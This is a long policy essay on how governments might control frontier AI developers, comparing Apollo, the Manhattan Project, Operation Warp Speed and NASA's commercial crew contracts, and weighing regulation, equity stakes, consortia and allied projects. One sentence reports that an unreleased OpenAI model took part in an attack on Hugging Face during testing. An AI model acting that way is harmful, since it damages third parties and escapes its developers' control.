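GAO studied 13 AI purchases and interviewed officials at five agencies. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying an automated decision system struggled to choose criteria for comparing bids. The General Services Administration received a chatbot it hadn't asked for because a vendor had added one to software for tracking building maintenance. The 13 purchases don't represent the whole government, but the shortage of experts at all five agencies suggests the problem may be widespread.

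This expertise is the easiest of NASA's advantages to recover. Under NASA's old 10 percent rule, agencies would spend about $290 million a year on it, or 29 times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The actual shortfall is smaller than that comparison suggests, since the Defense Department has its own testers. Recruiting would still be difficult at government salaries. But cost is a weak reason not to try, since the four technology companies invest more than $290 million every four hours.

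Agencies could also learn more from the purchases they already make. Officials at four agencies told GAO that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons from AI contracts. As a result, one office may copy a testing clause that another has already found useless.

### Who wants an Apollo programme for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In April 2025 Chessen, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, proposed Apollo as a better model.

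Chessen and Martell also want the United States to lead in AI, but they think a secret military project would make the public distrust the technology, as they believe happened to nuclear power because of its association with weapons. They also expect such a project to encourage a race with China to build data centres and power stations quickly, something China does very well. They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology, whose value will depend on how widely hospitals, schools and small firms use it.

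Their programme would therefore pay for AI education and for local advisers to small businesses, like the agricultural advisers who help American farmers. It would also fund safety research, shared data, more electricity, and technical approaches that companies neglect, and include diplomacy with China. Chessen and Martell admire Apollo mainly for its openness and wide benefits, and don't discuss how NASA controlled its contractors. This makes their proposal more practical than the name suggests, since a government can train teachers or fund neglected research without being any developer's main customer. But it would give the government little new control over frontier models.

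The White House has also compared the Genesis Mission to Apollo, but the mission's first two rounds of public funding totalled $613 million, about 0.5 per cent of what a new Apollo would cost in a year.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, used Apollo to estimate what a very large budget could buy. They started from NASA's whole budget at its peak, about 0.8% of US output, or $244 billion a year when they wrote. They estimated that this could support a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027, but also found that private purchases of Nvidia's chips were already on course to reach a similar total. Most of the benefit in their scenario would come from combining the companies' computing power in one project, which would multiply the largest project's share by four or five. A government would need legal authority or the companies'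 consent to do that. Apollo offers no precedent, because NASA did not have to take over a rival Moon programme.

### The Manhattan Project and nuclear analogies

The Manhattan Project cost much less than Apollo, at about $36 billion in today's money, according to a Reuters figure cited by TechRadar. The government also controlled it more tightly. The Army ran the project in secret, firms such as DuPont operated government-owned plants, and there was no existing commercial market for atomic bombs.

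In frontier AI, companies own the equipment and employ the experts, and much of the basic knowledge has been public for years. An American project could still take control of the largest data centres, but foreign researchers would keep the knowledge they already have.

Comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project remain popular. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she thinks they are useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a very consequential decision to release a model. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear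 states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

But a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when some of its many users use it maliciously. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public.

That difference seems to rule out the Manhattan Project as a model of control. A government mostly wants a bomb for deterrence, which it gets even if the bomb stays locked up, but a frontier model is valuable because people use it. Guards and secrecy can help protect model weights from theft, but they don't help identify which of a million users is planning a cyberattack.

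Nuclear history can still be useful in narrower ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it, including on treaties and domestic safety rules, and concludes that such comparisons can inform policy even when the technologies differ greatly. For instance, a nuclear regulator's methods for inspecting reactors may help an AI regulator whether or not AI resembles a bomb. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral would replace the nuclear comparison with the Human Genome Project, the largely public effort to read human DNA. That project had a well-defined goal and published its data quickly, but governments and charities paid for most of it.

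### Operation Warp Speed

Laye prefers Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It paid some companies for development and manufacturing, and promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. In July 2020, the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own development. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not run the programme, authorised the vaccine that December.

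Laye wants the government to define the goal for AI, set the tests, fund some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. He is certain that this would produce his automated researcher within a year. Vaccine makers had a much clearer task, because a trial could compare infections between people given the vaccine and people given a placebo.

Laye also cites a forecasting workshop as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project isn't feasible. Most of the 11 participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly. A group that small can't confirm Laye's claim, but its reasons were sensible: private companies already lead the field and employ most of the specialists.

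A government's promise to buy a product works best when companies would otherwise make too little of it. Frontier developers don't need a guaranteed market for their next general model, but they might need one for a product with few private buyers, such as a tool that detects engineered viruses in sewage. The government could promise $500 million for the first system that passed a public test, and pay nothing if none did.

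The government could also share the cost with AI companies. Benson Pham, writing in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, recommends learning from SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in the 1980s. The companies and the Defense Department each paid about half of its $200 million annual budget. Matching what the four technology companies now invest would cost the government $730 billion a year, so this approach could only work for a small area of shared research, such as methods for testing models.

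Warp Speed's separation of roles would be easier to copy. The officials who wanted a vaccine quickly did not decide whether it was safe enough. An AI programme could do the same, with one agency buying or promoting models and another, with its own budget and leadership, approving them.

### Commercial cargo and crew flights

NASA's later programmes for carrying cargo and astronauts to the International Space Station are a closer match for AI than Apollo. They began in 2006 with agreements that paid companies fixed amounts for reaching milestones. The companies contributed their own money, and they designed and owned their vehicles. When one of the first two winners, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private finance, NASA ended the agreement and chose another company.

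This approach could be much cheaper. NASA estimated in 2011 that it would have spent about $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by its traditional methods, whereas SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

For crewed flights, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts in 2014, worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It told the companies what the service had to achieve, including no more than a 1 in 270 risk of losing the crew on a mission, and left most of the design to them. But NASA had to certify each company's spacecraft before using it for regular crew flights. It certified SpaceX's capsule in November 2020, after a test flight with two astronauts.

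Boeing's capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, but it leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued the capsule was safe enough to bring them home. NASA disagreed, returned it empty, and later brought the astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule. Boeing had to pay most of the extra development costs, which by then exceeded $1 billion. NASA could overrule Boeing because it had engineers who understood the problem and another company that could bring the astronauts home.

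Federal AI contracts already have payment terms similar to those of these programmes. Denford and colleagues found that a growing number have a firm fixed price. Certification is much less developed, since few agencies have the staff to certify systems as NASA did.

NASA also had more influence as a customer than any agency has over a frontier developer. SpaceX was close to running out of money when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion cargo contract in December 2008. A similar contract would make little difference to a leading AI company now.

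NASA's certification covered only its own missions. In 2021 SpaceX flew four private passengers around the Earth in the same type of capsule. Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of such passengers, who fly at their own risk. If an agency certified AI models only for its own use, the public would be in a similar position, except that people harmed by somebody else's use of a model would not have agreed to the risk.

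### What a small customer can copy

Even an agency that is one customer among millions can set its own requirements and test a model against them before relying on it. It also needs the right to keep testing afterwards, because a model's reliability can decline as the data it handles change. FEMA gave up that right in one purchase when it used an existing contract to meet a deadline. GSA could prevent this by putting testing rights into the contracts that other agencies use.

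The agency also needs a second supplier, as NASA did when Boeing's capsule failed. Federal guidance already encourages agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere. A senior GSA official compared today's developers to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. Switching would still take work, but an agency that had kept its test cases could quickly check whether the replacement was good enough.

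NASA got most of its control over what companies built and when they stopped by paying for the work. A government that pays for very little AI development can't copy that control without a law, or without offering something developers want more than its money.

Electricity is the obvious candidate. Pham reports that new data centres in some areas wait up to seven years for a connection to the grid. If a data centre would earn $5 billion a year, connecting it a year sooner is worth far more to its owner than a $200 million contract. The federal government could offer sites on its land or faster permits to developers that accept outside testing, though states and grid operators control many of the decisions. Congress should set the conditions in advance. Otherwise, if a developer had a dispute with one department, another might stop processing its permits.

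## The argument that AI is too consequential to leave to corporations

The US government buys too little AI to control frontier developers as NASA controlled Apollo's contractors. Anyone who wants it to have more control has to justify that on other grounds, and the usual justification is that AI is too consequential to leave to private companies. Supporters tend to stress different parts of this argument, but in full it runs as follows:

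1. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people outside the companies that build it.
2. Competition punishes a developer for being more careful than its rivals.
3. Decisions that affect everyone need the public's consent.
4. Private control of AI gives a few people too much power.
5. Depending on a few firms weakens national security.

Therefore, governments should not leave AI to corporations.

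Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without evidence that public control would do better. A town with an unreliable private bus company gains nothing by taking it over if the council would run the buses worse. The conclusion is also vague. It could mean that companies should obey stricter rules, that a public agency should supervise their work as NASA supervised its contractors, or that the public should own the companies.

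### Harm to people outside the company

The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he attacks a bill that Anthropic is promoting in Congress. The bill would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people at a time.

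That reading is unfair. The figures determine when regulators could block a model, and a company whose model killed 30 people would still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. California's legislature had used the same figures a year earlier. Ackerman makes a stronger point when he cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hardly any of the people exposed to that risk work for Anthropic or own part of it.

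One reply is that the law already holds companies responsible for the harm they cause. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has quoted to Congress the view that existing laws on discrimination and data security apply to AI as they do to anything else. This is a good reply for ordinary harms, because a developer that expects to pay $1 million whenever its model leaks a hospital's records has a good reason to prevent leaks.

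Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion is considering a release that would earn it $5 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the profit. But the most the developer can lose is $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, and it still expects to profit from the release. Compensation would also come too late for the people killed. Legislators can partly address these problems by requiring safeguards or insurance before a release.

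Outsiders also receive many of the benefits. A patient cured by a drug that AI helped to find may gain far more than the developer earns from it, and a regulator who delays a model for a year could also cause deaths. The first premise therefore supports having someone weigh the harms and benefits to everyone, which won't always mean slowing down.

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, describes AI safety as a public good in which companies invest too little. A developer that pays for a better way to test models can't easily charge rivals that use it.

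Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and was previously a government supercomputing contractor, answers in *A critique of the call for public AI* that private investors have already funded companies whose founders thought their old employers neglected safety. His best example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, largely because of its competitors, which suggests that one company's good intentions have limited effect.

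### Competition and caution

Anthropic provided more evidence for the second premise when it filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't take further steps to slow development unless the whole industry does. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger to their business in these filings, so the warning about rivals may be somewhat overstated. Still, it matches what Anthropic did in February.

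Sitaraman and Pascal expected competition to push companies to release powerful models without enough testing. Lockwood replied that nobody credible in the industry planned to release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to the public as soon as it worked. Such a system would be extremely expensive to run, and companies guard their secrets closely.

Events since then have supported both sides. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, despite strong commercial reasons to sell it. But OpenAI's unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face during testing, so a company can do harm with a model it hasn't sold.

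Competition can also reward caution. A bank choosing between two models will probably prefer the one less likely to leak its customers' data. But the bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model less likely to help a stranger make a virus. Markets therefore give developers much more reason to protect their customers than to protect everyone else.

If competition is the problem, the remedy has to bind all the competitors. A government that bought one developer would be running a company with the same rivals. If it bought every American developer, it would still face Chinese ones, and governments can be reckless when they compete with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union weren't trying to make a profit, but they tested nuclear weapons in the open air, exposing many people to fallout, until they agreed to stop in a 1963 treaty.

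### Public consent

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he adds that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the MP who questioned him. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this.

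Burnham proposed four principles:

- People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

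He wants the G20 to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. For now he has asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing, and they can refuse both. Liam Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A principle of independent checking won't achieve much if the company being checked can decide what the public reads.

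Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a bill from September 2026. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and procedures for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

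According to its summary, the bill defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Taken literally, this definition is so broad that it could ban models already on sale. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability, so a voter might support the ban without realising what it covered. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it.

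Critics of this argument can answer that nobody voted on the car or the internet. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer credits America's success in technology to entrepreneurs who could experiment without asking permission. He notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. A public vote on each of these firms' products would probably have stopped several of them.

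The third premise is more convincing if it concerns only serious risks to strangers. A bookshop can choose its stock without the public's approval, but a nuclear power station needs a licence under rules that a legislature authorised. Voters consent to the rules, so they don't have to judge each reactor. A legislature could do the same for AI by deciding how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop, though none of the state laws does this.

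It is harder to say which public should consent. People in India will use a model that a company in San Francisco releases, and may suffer if it goes wrong, but they can't vote for Congress. An international agreement like Burnham's would help, though the G20 leaves out most of the world's countries.

Government control doesn't guarantee public consent either. The White House reviews new models under an unpublished framework, so American voters can't tell what their government has agreed to on their behalf.

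### Who controls Anthropic

In the later column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" between the people and a few very rich owners. He wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. Anthropic's filing lets readers check how few people control one leading developer.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and is worth about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the voting structure in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the total vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders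 own, carries the other 50.1% on almost every question, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five trustees, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. One seat on the trust is empty, and the current trustees include Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

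Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of what they own, so they could end up with about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose that share only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. An investor who bought every share in the offering, for $81.3 billion, still couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes.

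This arrangement has a reasonable case behind it. Anthropic designed the founders' extra votes partly to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Shareholders who wanted faster profits might press the company to cut safety work or release a model early. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, also says the structure could protect long-term research, but that it lets very few people decide about safety and acceptable uses. The founders can also use their votes to resist investors who want more caution.

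Anthropic's legal form adds only a mild check. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh shareholders' interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by Claude could sue over the harm, but not over the board giving too little weight to the public.

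This degree of control isn't unusual. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed their shares in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Few people worry if a coffee chain's founder can outvote the other owners. The fourth premise therefore depends on AI being much more powerful than most products, which the founders themselves believe.

Competition still limits what seven people can do. If Anthropic made Claude refuse to discuss a political party, its customers could switch to a rival. Competition protects them less if all the leading developers make the same choice, or if a developer's most important decisions concern models that customers never see.

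### How governments have used their power

Thierer's strongest objection is that a government takeover would concentrate power even more. A customer who dislikes one company's model can try another, but a government that controlled every leading developer could influence the output of all their models. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation and warns that a government with a monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

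Recent events support this worry. Thierer writes that the Trump administration has taken stakes or special "golden shares" in about a dozen companies and used its rights over U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Criticism of government stakes also comes from outside the free-market right. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick attacks Republicans for giving the government shares in private firms after years of calling Democrats socialists.

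The US government's older record is worse, even though the agencies involved answered to elected presidents throughout. In the 1960s the Federal Bureau of Investigation bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for more than a decade.

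Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge these abuses, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any AI the government runs. They also argue that governments are easier to correct than companies, because Congress, the courts and the press can all intervene. The phone records programme partly supports their argument, since a court found it unlawful in 2015 and Congress ended it that year. But this happened only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, had revealed the programme. Lockwood also asks why strict privacy rules should apply only to public AI, since people need the same protection from companies.

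Thierer's airline example is good evidence against letting officials decide which AI companies may compete, but not against letting them decide whether a model is safe. In his argument about economic regulation, he cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and concluded that it served the airlines it regulated rather than their passengers. The board controlled routes and fares, and Congress abolished it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, survived, and flying became both cheaper and safer.

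Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable rules as alternatives to public ownership. He also lists licensing and review procedures among the dangers of nationalisation, though a government can require a licence without owning any part of a company.

### Dependence on a few firms

Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, make the fullest case for the fifth premise. If the government has only a few possible suppliers, it may have to accept their prices and terms. A supplier might also withhold something vital because its owner disagrees with government policy. Their main example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. In 2023 Musk acknowledged withholding service to prevent a Ukrainian attack.

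The proposal for "public AI" has two parts. The first is a "public option", in which the government has its own data centres, models and technical staff alongside private ones. The United States has taken small steps towards this, such as a research programme that gives scientists computing time, but these rely on private companies for much of their equipment. The Energy Department once requested $455 million for its own AI programme.

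The second part is regulation like that for railways and electricity companies. The United States once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway could charge rival mines ruinous prices. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from also developing models. Another would require chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal would also restrict foreign ownership.

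Sitaraman and Pascal reject the idea that America needs large, lightly regulated companies to compete with China. Supporters of this idea often point to Bell Labs, where researchers at the telephone company AT&T invented the transistor. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a heavily regulated monopoly whose regulated profits paid for the laboratory. They also doubt that technology companies will always put American interests first, since many have worked hard to sell in China or depend on it for manufacturing.

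Lockwood thinks the plan for a public option would fail because the government couldn't hire the people it needed. Leading AI researchers would have to earn more than the president, and many would dislike slow decisions and colleagues who couldn't be fired. When Congress failed to pass a budget, Lockwood was still paid only because he worked for a contractor. A government data centre full of expensive chips might sit idle in the same situation. He also rejects comparisons with the Moon landing, since no company could have profited from it.

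He prefers the way the Energy Department runs its supercomputers. Contractors operate its laboratories and technology firms build the machines, so the government has had leading computers for decades without making chips or employing all the staff itself.

These are powerful objections to a government project that tries to match the leading developers, but they are less convincing against hiring people to test models, which doesn't require the government to train a leading model of its own. Britain has already built a respected team of testers. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

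Lockwood was also too confident about companies. He wrote in 2024 that he couldn't picture a successful technology firm withholding an important product from the government over a policy disagreement. The closest case since then is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would have been much more dangerous if no rival had been ready to take Anthropic's place.

Dependence on a single supplier is probably more dangerous for chips than for models. An agency can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in months, but the whole AI industry would struggle for years without Nvidia. Rules that keep several chip and cloud companies in business may therefore do more for national security than a government chatbot would.

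Equal treatment would also conflict with some safety measures. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, and Burnham wants developers to keep powerful models away from dangerous users. A strict rule that developers must serve everyone would forbid both. Congress would need to let companies refuse customers for security reasons without letting them use those reasons to refuse a competitor.

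### Regulation, supervision or ownership

Each premise supports some kinds of public control much better than others.

| Premise | Regulation | Supervision as contractors | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Strong support | Support for government projects only | Weak support |
| Competition punishes caution | Strong support, if the rules bind every rival | Weak support | Weak support |
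| Public consent | Strong support | Support for government projects only | Some support |
| Concentrated private power | Some support | Weak support | Some support, with serious dangers |
| Dependence on a few firms | Some support | Strong support | Strong support for some public computers and staff, weak for taking over companies |

The case for regulation is the strongest. It needs only the first two premises, which even Anthropic largely accepts. A law can apply to every developer in a country, including those that sell nothing to the government, and it can require precautions before anyone is hurt. Thierer would want the rules to be few and general, but his evidence about state ownership isn't evidence against regulation. The main danger is that the companies end up writing the rules.

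Supervising developers as contractors makes sense where the government depends on the product, such as a model that plans an army's supplies. It does little to address the first two premises, because the contract wouldn't cover the version sold to other customers.

Public ownership has the weakest support. The best argument for it is that power is too concentrated, and regulation leaves the founders in charge of whatever the rules don't cover. But a takeover would transfer that power to officials and might not spread it more widely. Ackerman's version also faces a legal obstacle, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sitaraman and Pascal make a much more modest proposal for public facilities alongside private companies.

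People who support one of these conclusions don't always support the others. Burnham wants rules and independent checks. Sanders has separately argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies, but his bill with Casar wouldn't transfer any shares. Someone could reasonably support the bill and oppose public ownership, or the reverse.

Government ownership also wouldn't remove the need for a regulator. The US government owned the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made parts for nuclear weapons, and hired Rockwell to run it. It took investigators from outside the agency that supervised Rockwell to expose environmental crimes at the plant. Federal agents raided it in 1989, and Rockwell later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million.

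## Forms of greater public control

A government has several ways to control frontier AI that fall between ordinary regulation and full public ownership. It could use its existing powers more forcefully, acquire shares in developers, organise them into a consortium, or build AI jointly with allies. The most drastic proposal would move all American frontier development into a single government project.

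### Soft nationalization through existing powers

Soft nationalization can begin without a new law, because governments already have powers over contracts, exports and industrial production. The Cairo Review expects the United States to use them in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and large computing clusters. They would then set conditions on who may use a model, and later bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. Outright seizure would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The government had reached the second stage by the summer of 2026, when it reportedly approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one.

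The Defense Production Act could give the government more control. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, though President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. The act's main power is to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. If a cloud company had promised all 100,000 of its best chips to customers and the Pentagon ordered the use of 60,000, the company would have to serve the Pentagon and make other customers wait. The company would still own the chips, and the government would pay to use them.

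The president may have broader powers under the same act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the act also covers the distribution of essential supplies and facilities. The government could conceivably reserve all the largest clusters for its own project, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this use is legally contested. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reads the act more narrowly, as a way to give the government priority. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but didn't, so no court had to decide whether it can force a developer to drop its restrictions.

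Officials can act quickly under these powers, but they tend to decide each case as it arises, and delays mostly hurt companies. The Cairo Review warns that each intervention also makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access. Greater control over American models could therefore lead more of the world's users to switch to models the US government can't control.

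According to the same article, Washington could move towards seizing AI developers if a model had plainly dangerous abilities, officials learned about an advance too late, the military came to depend on AI, or China made a breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. China has far more influence over its companies, but it is unlikely to seize them either, according to The Cairo Review. A developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind no matter how many chips the state gave it.

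### Government equity stakes

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans a share of the AI companies.

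OpenAI had talked to White House officials for over a year about donating 1 to 5% of its shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns with citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The donation would cost taxpayers nothing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as being at an early stage. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman wanted every leading developer to give 5%. Anthropic did not take part, and Sanders wanted the companies to give half their shares.

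At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. The stake would give the government very little control, less than it already has under export law. A larger stake might not add much, since the holders of all Anthropic's Class A shares together can't outvote its founders on most questions. Officials who wanted control would have to negotiate for special rights in addition to the shares, such as a veto over releases.

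Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of conflicts of interest in regulation. If a safety review cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public fund would lose $4.25 billion, and officials might hesitate to order the review. Corporate tax already gives the government an interest in AI profits, but every company pays it at the same rate. A stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic. Altman's wider plan would reduce this favouritism, though officials might still regulate the whole industry too leniently.

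The timing of OpenAI's offer of shares to the government also invites suspicion. Reports of the talks appeared on 2 July 2026, while officials were reviewing GPT-5.6 and the company was still limiting it at the White House's request. The two matters may have been unrelated.

### A consortium of American companies

In a government-led consortium, officials would bring several developers into one project, decide when training starts and stops, and receive the finished model. The Genesis Mission involves many of the same companies, but they contribute tools for science and don't build a frontier model together.

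The government would need to sign a contract with each company and give the companies some protection against antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act can protect companies that cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Congress might not have to spend much, because the companies already have the chips and the money. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the companies' computing power could make the largest project four or five times bigger.

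The obvious weakness is that each company would have to show its training methods to competitors, whose engineers would remember them after the project ended. OpenAI did promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. This "merge and assist" clause left OpenAI to judge whether another project qualified.

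### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a US-led project with companies and democratic allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies belong to three tiers. Countries that contribute more receive more technology and get their aircraft sooner. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

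The allies would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would then build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model on it as a trial. If this worked, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might then have to sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would make it close to a monopoly.

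Allies and investors would share the cost, but the US government would make the final decisions, though allies could object or withdraw. Belfield compares this arrangement with a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria, and ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and safety. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments.

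The argument for sharing costs has weakened. In 2024 Belfield thought a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms. Four of them together now expect to invest more than $700 billion in one year. The allies' control over the chip supply chain is a better reason to include them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes many of the chips themselves, so an American project could hardly proceed without both companies.

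A right to be consulted may not satisfy these allies. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order covered every foreign user of Fable 5, including those in friendly countries. A government that had paid a tenth of the project's cost would want a guarantee that the US government couldn't suddenly cut off its access.

### A jointly owned developer

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and other middle powers build a frontier AI developer together, without the United States. Its model is Airbus, which European governments created because their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing.

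Each country would contribute a national organisation, such as the French developer Mistral or Japan's public laboratory RIKEN. The joint company would train the main models, share computing power and sell one product. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Governments would buy shares to fund the company and promise that public services would use the models. The legal form is undecided and could be a merger, a cooperative or a looser federation.

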